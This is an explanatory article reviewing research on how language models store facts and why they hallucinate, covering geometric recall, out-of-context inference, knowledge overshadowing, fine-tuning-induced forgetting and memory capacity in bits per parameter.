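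Some of the successes mean less than they appear to, because these studies score only the first token of an answer. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and a linear formula can match that token without identifying any university.

### Readouts from pretrained models

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* repeats its readout test on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The researchers used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the subject's hidden state to the output vector for the first token of the answer.

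For people not used to train the maps, the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. For films, the range was 33% to 46%. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, limited to those each model could recall, it was 53% to 55%, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

The maps worked less well on the input embeddings than on the hidden states of later layers, usually those in the upper half of the network. Some of the signal in the embeddings may come from the names themselves, since a surname often suggests a country or a language.

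The pretrained models therefore contain the kind of structure the theory predicts, but the evidence that they use it is weaker than for the small models. The researchers did not repeat the interventions or the replacement of all the facts in the pretrained models, and they describe their evidence from these models as correlational.

### The mother of the wife

To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", a model must identify x's wife and then her mother. The embedding of x contains a code that identifies his wife, but it does not contain her embedding, which is where the model stores who her mother is. The model looks up embeddings only for tokens in its input, so it cannot look up the wife's embedding after identifying her partway through the network. If it first writes her name, the name becomes part of its input, and the model can then find her mother in a single step.

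A model that has to answer immediately needs another way to get from the wife to her mother. The researchers describe two and compare them with writing out the steps. The table shows what each method requires for a chain of k relations, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, with all facts in the MLP layers | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
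| Immediate answer, with all chained answers in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Written intermediate steps | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In the first method, each layer looks up one step, so every layer needs access to the complete table of facts. In the second, the embedding of x also has to include the answer for every combination of relations, such as his wife's mother or his mother's wife's employer. With 16 relations, each subject has 256 two-step answers and 65,536 four-step answers.

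A counting argument shows that a model answering immediately needs either long embeddings or large layers. Its parameters must hold enough bits to distinguish all the possible sets of facts, so the layers must hold any bits that don't fit in the embeddings. For embeddings of intermediate length, the researchers' lower limit on layer size is well below the size their constructions need, and they leave this gap unresolved.

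In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost always right, even on chains of four with 16 relations. Models that had to answer immediately did much worse as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. The comparison favours written steps, because training supplied the correct intermediate answers and the models had only one layer to chain facts without writing out the steps, while large language models have dozens.

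These results don't conflict with the path-star experiment, in which models answered many-step questions immediately. They could do so because all the nodes on a path could share one vector, which doesn't work when relations are random. Real facts probably fall between these two cases. For example, the native language of someone's wife is often the same as their own.

### A folder for each subject

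In the construction behind the theorem, the vector that holds all the facts about one subject works like a record in an archive. The subject's token is the address, and each block of the vector is a field for one relation. Editing the second block of Curie's embedding could change her occupation to violinist without affecting her birthplace or anyone else's occupation. The interventions suggest that trained models come fairly close to this.

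Evidence for geometric memory is therefore not necessarily evidence against an archive. But the experiments with learned embeddings do count against the narrower claim that the MLP holds a separate entry for each fact.

The vectors still differ from folders in ways that matter for errors. An embedding's position is determined by the facts it holds, while a folder's position in an alphabetical cabinet is unrelated to most of its contents. Two Polish-speaking physicists born in different cities would have the same second and third blocks, and so similar embeddings. Attributes also partly merge when there are too few dimensions, which doesn't happen to folders when a cabinet runs out of space.

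The comparison is also less exact in pretrained models, because most names consist of several tokens. When the researchers trained a small model on sentences about real entities, linear maps recovered 71% of the attributes of unseen subjects from the embeddings, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment where every entity had its own token. An ordinary language model has no row in its embedding table reserved for one person, so its early layers have to assemble the person's vector each time the name appears.

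Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two accounts of storage "need not compete", because the early and middle layers may look up a subject's attributes much as an associative memory would, and the geometric account may describe the resulting vector. The lookup can also retrieve the wrong person's attributes. For the actor Barry Sobel, the words that ranked highest in OLMo-3-7B's hidden state included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which apparently came from the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

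## Inferring a programming language from a country of residence

OLMo-3-7B apparently mixed up two men who share a surname. When two people share a fact, a model may also give one of them an attribute that it learned only about the other. Suppose the training text states that Alice lives in France and speaks French, and that Raul also lives in France. "French" is then a sensible answer to which language Raul speaks. If the text instead states that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, "Java" is a poor answer to which language Raul codes in, because living in France has little to do with Java.

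Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that language models reach both answers through out-of-context reasoning. The model draws a conclusion by connecting separate facts from its training, none of which appear in the prompt.

### Four people per country

The researchers made up 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group was born in the same country and coded in the same language, such as Brazil and Assembly. The languages were Python, Julia, Assembly, C and MATLAB; Raul and Java are only the paper's illustration. The training text gave the country of birth for all 20 people in a group but the programming language for only four of them. The researchers then tested the model on the languages of the other 16.

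The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on this pairing and on four others. For each test person, they sorted ten candidate answers by probability: the five possible first attributes and the five possible second ones. They then recorded the rank of the answer that the group's pattern predicts, counting from 0 for the most probable. A random order would give a mean rank of 4.5. A model that ranked the five programming languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would score 2.0.

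| Model | City → its real language | City → a wrong language | Country → programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 |

A predicted answer that isn't ranked first has a rank of at least 1, so OLMo's mean rank of 0.15 means that it ranked the predicted programming language first for at least 85% of the test people. Qwen's 3.63 is worse than the 2.0 expected from guessing among the five languages. On the other two pairings, all five models had mean ranks below 2.0, from 0.17 to 1.28 for predicting someone's music from their sport and from 0.82 to 1.84 for predicting a disliked colour from a profession.

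The models did best on the real languages, probably because these agree with what the models learned in pretraining, as Huang and colleagues suggest. But a model that already associates Paris with French may hardly need the four examples, so the first column doesn't show how much it learned from them. The second column is a cleaner test because the training text for it had Parisians speaking Mandarin and people in Tokyo speaking Marathi. Gemma still extended the pattern to most of the other residents, while Mistral and Qwen did no better than guessing.

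The results depend on the learning rate. The researchers tried six rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the lowest test rank. The table therefore shows how strong the tendency can be, and ordinary fine-tuning might produce a weaker one.

They also tried 500 real names from PopQA, assigning each person one of ten birthplaces and one of ten sports, with both attributes given for half the people. Mean ranks ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. (Llama's 2.29 has a reported standard error of 4.26, which is larger than three runs with that mean could produce and is presumably a misprint.)

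It is debatable whether "Assembly" is an error. In the training text, all four people from Brazil whose programming language is known use Assembly, and nobody from another country does. Someone who knew nothing else about countries or programming would make the same guess. It is a bad guess only in light of background knowledge, which these models presumably have from pretraining, yet most of them made it anyway. The remaining people are invented and no text states which language they use, so the answer is unsupported rather than false, and the score even counts it as correct.

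### One matrix or two

To find out where the tendency comes from, Huang and colleagues studied a model with a single attention layer and no MLP. An attention layer multiplies its input by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O. Because there is no nonlinear step between them, theorists often merge the two into one matrix, W = OVᵀ. This doesn't change what the layer can compute if O and V are wide enough.

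Merging the matrices changes what the layer learns. The researchers trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving the second attribute for only one person per group. Both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing attributes, with a test loss of zero.

In the merged matrix, each person has a column with one entry for every possible answer. The only training example about Raul gives his country, so it never favours one programming language over another. Huang and colleagues proved that, from a symmetric start, all the language entries in his column stay equal throughout training. With 20 languages, none can get a probability above 5%.

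With separate matrices, V holds a vector for each person and O a vector for each answer, and the score depends on their dot product. Training raises the score for France for both Alice and Raul, which turns their vectors in similar directions, just as it gave nodes on the same path of a graph similar embeddings. Training also raises Alice's score for Java, which moves the vector for Java towards hers and therefore towards Raul's. This raises Raul's score for Java too, although no training example pairs him with a programming language.

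### Filling in a blank

The formal version of this argument concerns which solution gradient descent finds when many fit the training data equally well. The weights in such a model keep growing as training continues, so the theory describes their direction. This is the direction of the smallest weights that give every correct answer in the training data a score at least 1 higher than any other answer's.

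"Smallest" has a different meaning for each version. For the merged matrix, it means the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For separate matrices, it means the smallest nuclear norm. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular vectors of length one, each with a weight called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these weights. The connection comes from the fact that

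nuclear norm of W = the minimum of ½(‖O‖² + ‖V‖²) over all O and V with OVᵀ = W,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Keeping the two factors small therefore keeps the nuclear norm of their product small.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the difference. Let the rows stand for Alice and Raul and the columns for France and Java, with a 1 for each fact in the training text and an unknown x for Raul and Java:

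[1, 1; 1, x].

| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so minimizing it leaves the blank unfilled. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, so minimizing it fills in Java for Raul. At x = 1 the two rows are identical and the matrix can be written as a single outer product, while any other value requires a sum of two. The matrix doesn't represent whether one fact causes the other, so it would be the same if the second column stood for speaking French.

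Huang and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the margin by which the inferred answer outscores the alternatives. If the correct answers in training have a margin of at least 1, the inferred answer has a margin of at least √(m/n), capped at 1, where m is the number of people per group with both attributes and n is the number with only the first. With m = 4 and n = 16, the bound is 0.5. It is above zero even with one person per group who has both attributes, which is consistent with how few examples the large models needed.

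The proof assumes that the model attends equally to the person and the relation. It also doesn't guarantee that training with separate matrices reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, although the researchers conjecture that it does. Unlike the model in the proof, large language models have MLP layers and start from pretrained weights. The theory makes their behaviour less surprising, but nobody has shown that the nuclear norm causes it.

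### When a common answer displaces a rare one

Raul's programming language was missing from the training text, but a model can also give a common, wrong answer when the text contained the correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

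To test the effect in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of prompt was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then divided how often a model wrongly gave the common answer to the rare prompt by how often it correctly gave that answer to the common prompt. In Llama-2-7B, as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1, this ratio rose from 46% to 71% for questions about when an event happened and from 73% to 83% for questions containing "not".

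Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned such measurements into a formula. If R is the ratio just described, then

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) and R = γ log(S/S₀),

each with the other two quantities held constant. P is how many times as common the dominant kind of example is, S is the size of the model, and the remaining symbols are constants to be fitted. L is the length of the prompt's shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the prompt from more common ones about the country, so L is 7. One model answered it with "Kim Jong Un".

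The researchers fitted the formula to models trained from scratch on random token sequences and used it to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, so a predicted rate of 54% might turn out to be 50%. A logarithm can't describe a percentage indefinitely because it would eventually exceed 100%, and on the random sequences Mistral-7B had already reached 99.8% by 50:1. The 2024 figures also follow a logarithm only loosely. The two doublings from 25:1 to 100:1 should add equal amounts, but in Llama-2-7B's answers about dates they added 8.4 and 11.7 points. The formula is also hard to apply to ordinary training data, where nobody can count every wording of a fact.

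The claim about size bears most on the causes of confident errors, because if limited capacity were the cause, larger models should make fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that they make more, and attribute the mistakes to overgeneralization. The evidence in the earlier paper is thin, however. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random sequences was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, changed little through 1.4 billion, and was 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Still, the largest of these models has more than seventeen times as many parameters as the smallest and does no better, so limited capacity probably isn't the cause.

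Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, increased the error rate. When the value and output matrices are separate, weight decay keeps the nuclear norm small by penalizing ½(‖O‖² + ‖V‖²). The two groups may therefore have studied the same pressure towards shared structure, although neither tested this.

Interference is another possible explanation. Suppose that each word in a prompt contributes a vector of length one, perpendicular to those of all other words, and that the prompt's key is the sum of these vectors, rescaled to length one. Two seven-word prompts that differ in one word then have keys with an overlap of 6/7, or 0.86. If an outer-product memory stores the common fact ten times and the rare one once, the rare prompt gives the common answer a score of 8.6 and its own answer a score of 1. Sharing more words increases the overlap,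 and repeating the common fact more often increases its weight, which is consistent with the effects of L and P. Gradient descent would correct this imbalance if it continued long enough, because it adjusts the weights after each error instead of adding up copies. Neither paper examined the models' hidden states to check whether such overlap caused the errors.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar confusion in an embedding model for document search. Each test list contained related words, such as "bed" and "tired", but omitted another related word, such as "sleep". With a similarity cut-off strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the model still accepted 58% of the omitted words as having been on the list. People falsely remember about 55% of them. This shows that similarity alone can produce false recognition, but the model doesn't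 generate text, so the finding isn't evidence that language models make factual errors this way.

A model often still assigns some probability to the rarer answer when a more common one overshadows it. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the full prompt with those for the same prompt without the neglected word, and favoured the tokens that the word had made more likely. On their test of random sequences, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. The method discards any token with less than a hundredth of the top token's probability, so the correct token must have met that threshold whenever the method produced it.

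### First place with what probability?

None of the results for large models shows how confident the models were in their wrong answers. A mean rank of 0 means that the predicted answer always came first among ten candidates, whether it had 99% of the probability or 11%. The ranking also leaves out every other continuation, so the model might have given a higher probability to a language that wasn't on the list. The researchers also didn't ask the models to decline when they lacked the answer. The overshadowing rates count answers that the models produced, which is closer to an assertion but still doesn't establish a high token probability.

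The one-layer model had a test loss of zero, which means that it gave the inferred attribute practically all the probability. By that measure, its answers were confident despite having no support in the data about the person. The theory also predicts confident answers. If long training puts every known answer 10 logits ahead of its rivals, then with 4 complete examples and 16 incomplete ones per group, each inferred answer is at least 5 logits ahead. Against nine rivals, that is a probability of at least 94%, and it rises as the weights grow. We can't tell from the rank of Gemma's answer whether it was anywhere near as sure that Daniel Gray, born in Brazil, codes in Assembly.

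## Teaching new facts about invented cities

Teaching a model new facts can also spoil its answers about subjects that the new text never mentions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model on short questions and answers, some of which it already knew. The model was slow to learn the answers it didn't know, but as it learned more of them, its errors on questions it had previously answered correctly increased roughly linearly.

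The errors even spread to unrelated kinds of questions. After training on facts it didn't know about where places are, the model could give wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer, which would make these errors a failure to report ignorance. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues now argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that interference is a main cause.

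### Sixteen thousand questions

Kaplan and colleagues first tested which facts a model already knew. They took questions about four relations, such as the country a place is in and the language of a written work, and asked the model each one 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen examples. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right, and they set aside the rest.

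They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They kept a separate set of known facts out of the training data to see what happened to the rest of the model's knowledge. Most experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned to answer in the expected format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts. By the end it could answer 94.6% of them, but its accuracy on the held-out facts had fallen to 78%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

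The pattern was the same in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which lost 11 to 12 points. Leading commercial models are much larger, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would lose.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had known less firmly. The smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% on facts it had answered correctly in some but not all of the 20 trials. Accuracy also fell on some facts when the new facts were left out. On weakly known facts, for which the right answer was never the model's first choice in any trial, accuracy fell from about 15% before fine-tuning to 4% or 5% after the model trained only on facts it knew well.

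Kaplan and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes errors about facts the model never knew. They also point out that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights, and that fine-tuning may have damaged only the model's ability to retrieve them.

### What happens to confidence

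The study measured accuracy but did not report the probabilities the model assigned to its wrong answers. The training examples contained bare answers, so the model would presumably state a wrong country without hedging, even if it assigned that country a low probability.

Other experiments on fine-tuning did measure probabilities, with mixed results. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one odd text at a time, such as a passage that associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", though it had been fairly certain of a different answer before training. Across 1,320 texts, a word intruded like this mainly if the model had given it a probability below about 0.1% in its original passage before training. But Sun and colleagues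 measured intrusion as the ratio of the word's probability after training to its probability before, so a word that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand scores very high even though it is still very unlikely to appear.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) tracked confidence and accuracy in Llama 3 8B as it trained on quiz questions. When the model already knew the material, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When the material was new, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training only on known facts protected accuracy best in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, but it may therefore cause more overconfidence than training on new ones. The quiz experiment did not test whether training damaged other facts, so it doesn't show how confident a model is when it puts Milan in the wrong country.

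Models can become overconfident without fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in their training data. Fine-tuning the models later on new people quickly damaged the associations stored in the MLP layers.

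### Bergadena

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the lost facts. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, including those the model couldn't have answered, and the model may copy that behaviour. In that case, the names of the new subjects shouldn't matter. If the weights are running out of room, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, regardless of the names. If the cause is interference, new subjects should do more damage the more their keys overlap with those of subjects the model already knows.

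To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers invented places and randomly assigned each one to a real country. In some runs, they made city-like names by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In others, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They kept the question the same throughout and varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million.

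The model learned all the new facts in every run. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million city-like names and by about 4 with a million identifiers.

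This is strong evidence against the explanation that the memory is full, since the same weights could take in a million extra facts with very little loss. The evidence against copied behaviour is weaker, because the identifiers all begin with "Loc_" and look nothing like city names. The model could learn to answer arbitrarily for such strings without changing how it answers about real places. A habit learned on a city-like name such as Bergadena would transfer to Milan much more easily. A sharper test would check whether the wrong country given for Milan tends to be the one the model has just learned for the most similar invented names, which interference predicts and a general habit of guessing does not.

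The researchers checked whether the damage depends on the degree of similarity. They made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with tokens from the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for each kind of name and for real cities. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

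| Invented name | Cosine with real cities, last layer | Loss on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity across all four points, but four points are few, and a habit that spreads to similar questions would produce the same order. However, the hidden states of the real entities also moved. The researchers compared each entity's state in a middle layer with its state before fine-tuning, using one minus the cosine similarity. This distance rose to about 0.05 early in training for both kinds of name. It then stayed there with identifiers but kept rising to about 0.11 with city-like names, as one would expect if the new facts were disturbing the stored ones.

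### A law for forgetting

In an outer-product memory, a training step on one place also shifts the scores for every place with an overlapping key. If k stands for a place's key and u for a country's output vector, one step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece changes Milan's score for any country y by

η u_y·(u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadena·k_Milan).

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the countries' output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each country for Bergadena. The first part is how strongly the new fact pushes towards country y. The second part is the overlap between Bergadena and Milan, which determines how much of that push reaches Milan.

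Thousands of new facts push towards many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel and the remainder behaves like random noise. Kaplan and colleagues derive that the probability of forgetting Milan's country depends on

m / (η√(S/d)),

and rises as this ratio falls. Here m is the margin by which Italy outscored every other country before fine-tuning, d is the dimension of the keys, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new places. Doubling every overlap therefore does as much damage as quadrupling the number of facts. The margin could explain why half-known facts suffered most, because they presumably started with a smaller lead.

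The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the hidden states of real entities did move. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, whereas the experiments reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and use the law only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting than others.

Even some of those predictions fail if we put the measured cosines directly into the formula. For 10,000 city-like names, S is about 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. For a million identifiers, it is about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000, which is 40 times as large, so the identifiers should cause far more forgetting. They caused less, at most 4 points compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes from a direction that all the keys share. The new facts were spread evenly over the countries, so their pushes along a shared direction would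 largely cancel. The law may then hold for the remaining overlap, but the researchers did not measure that separately.

### Shared wording

A question about Bergadena and one about Milan differ only in the name. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think the shared wording contributes to hallucination too. They worked mainly with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. The model first learned facts about some of these people in further pretraining. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one type, such as universities, its accuracy on the known facts of that type fell by more than half.

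The model had also come to attend less to the person's name when producing the answer. It must then rely more on the rest of the question, which makes questions about different people look much alike. Dang and colleagues tested this by training on one reasoning task with unknown facts, then measuring accuracy on that task and variants of it. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task, by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording.

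Short factual questions share many words, which could help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw errors spread to unrelated relations. It is less certain whether weaker attention to the name causes the errors. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their old values, the model made fewer errors both on the affected type of fact and on real questions from Wikidata. On the Wikidata questions, however, its attention to the names fell further than without the penalty.

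### Preventing the damage

The simplest protection is to stop the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention layers. They also tried updating only the MLP layers, and keeping all the original weights fixed while training a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter.

| Training method | New facts learned, % | Held-out facts correct, % |
|---|---|---|
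| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| MLP layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| LoRA adapter | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention weights preserves the old facts because the model learns almost none of the new ones. That suits a developer who wants to change only a model's format or manner. But according to one of the paper's appendices, training all the attention weights doesn't prevent forgetting, and only a single attention matrix may change. This contradicts the paper's figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

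Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while holding its other answers in place. The researchers first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then train on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λL_distill.

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. The second, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same text. The held-out facts benefit even though they are not in that text, and their hidden states drift no further than with random identifiers.

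Penalties on changes to the weights themselves protected the old facts much less. One reason, according to Kaplan and colleagues, is that such a penalty does not depend on which stored facts a change will affect, while interference appears directly in the scores of rival answers. Matching the teacher on its 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough to protect the old facts, but matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect.

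Under self-distillation, the model loses about 2 points from the 93% peak. The gap is 5 points when compared with training only on known facts. The developer also has to run the teacher alongside the model, and with a stronger penalty the model learns the new facts much more slowly.

Accuracy scores may also hide low confidence in the new answers. The teacher gives most of these answers almost no probability, so one term of the loss pushes their probability up while the other pushes it down. If both terms count every token equally, then at the researchers' settings they balance when a token of a new answer has between 50% and 65% of the probability. The answer still ranks first, but with much less probability than ordinary training would give it.

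Dang and colleagues found that the order of the training data also matters. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came at the end of training, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on known facts throughout. Shuffling the same data gave lower accuracy. This remedy takes little extra work, but the developer has to know which facts the model has already learned.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried their remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on 229 factual questions was 7.4 points below the best in any run, compared with 1.7 points below it after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. In comparisons scored by a second model, the attention-only model's responses beat the reference answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary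 fine-tuning and 52.3% after self-distillation, but scores for the same untrained model varied by 2 points between runs. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six questions.

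## Telling real book numbers from false ones under limited memory

Kaplan and colleagues taught a model a million facts about invented places, and it still had room for more. Those facts take fewer than 8 million bits, which is far less than one bit for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a fact that picks one of 200 countries takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Whether a model ever runs out of room depends on how many bits each parameter can hold.

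### Two bits per parameter, or three and a half

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this with invented biographies. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. That allows about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people, knowing which of 160 million possible names exist adds 4 bits per person.

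They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch and calculated how many of these bits each model had learned, leaving out the wording around the facts. For example, a person's birth city is one of 200 possible cities, which amounts to 7.6 bits. A model has learned all 7.6 bits if it gives the correct city a probability of 100%, 6.6 bits if it gives it 50%, and none if it gives it 1 in 200.

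Each appearance of a fact in the training text, in whatever wording, is one exposure. After 1,000 exposures, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

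Models without MLP layers also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by more than a third. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Useless text in the training data did far more damage. When it made up seven eighths of the data, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures, or half as much if a special token was put in front of the useful text. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without the token. A model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far less than 2 bits per parameter about rare subjects.

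Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. If a model gives the whole sequence a probability of P, writing it down with the model's help takes −log₂ P bits, and the rest of the 704 bits must be stored in the model. They added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

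Numerical precision doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. Both groups mainly trained in 16-bit precision, and when Morris and colleagues switched to 32 bits, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate made by quantization (rounding the parameters), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the models' probabilities before any rounding.

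The gap probably has more to do with what each group counted. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of every token. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences and connect each name to its attributes in many wordings, which takes up weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not count that learning.

Repetition may also contribute to the gap. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so a model with 100,000 sequences to learn saw each one about 20,000 times. They also trained one model on sets of 4 million and 8 million sequences, and at that rate it saw each sequence only about 500 and 250 times, respectively. It stored about 18% and 45% less than it did with smaller sets, and they expected the totals to keep rising with more training. Neither group applied both measures to the same models, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference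 explains.

### Guessing a model's size from what it knows

If larger models can store more facts, the facts a model has stored should indicate its size, even when its developer keeps the size secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some were about the year a little-known institution was founded, others about the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist.

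Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variance. Estimates of a model's size from its accuracy have a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in each direction, so a model estimated at 100 billion parameters could have anywhere from about 33 billion to 300 billion. If a model refuses questions it could have answered, the estimate is only a lower bound.

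For the models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use at any one time, which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the weights. But the trend doesn't show that any model had used up its capacity. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so part of the trend may come from the training data.

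Li also found that models with shared weights tend to give the same wrong answers to rare questions. The agreement was strong enough to help identify related models. So at least some wrong answers must come from the weights rather than from a fresh random choice each time.

### A list that never misses a member

A memory with too few bits could forget some facts, or keep them all but confuse them with falsehoods. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that confusion can be the best use of the space. They start from the Bloom filter, a 1970 method for storing a list in very little memory.

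Suppose a library wants to check whether a 13-digit number is the ISBN of one of its books, but doesn't have enough memory to store the full list. It starts with a long row of zeros. A fixed formula turns each book's ISBN into several positions in the row, and the library changes the zeros there to ones. To check a number, it computes that number's positions and accepts the number if those positions all contain ones.

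The filter accepts every real ISBN because the library has set all of that number's positions. It also accepts a false number if other books happen to have set all of that number's positions. A longer row makes this rarer but uses more memory.

Guo and Li treat a language model as a similar device. It stores a set of facts in its weights and scores any plausible claim from 0 to 1 by how likely the claim is to be one of those facts. They assume that the facts follow no pattern and that every other claim is false. The second assumption excludes errors about true facts that never appeared in training. With enough memory, the model could avoid all errors. Storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits per number.

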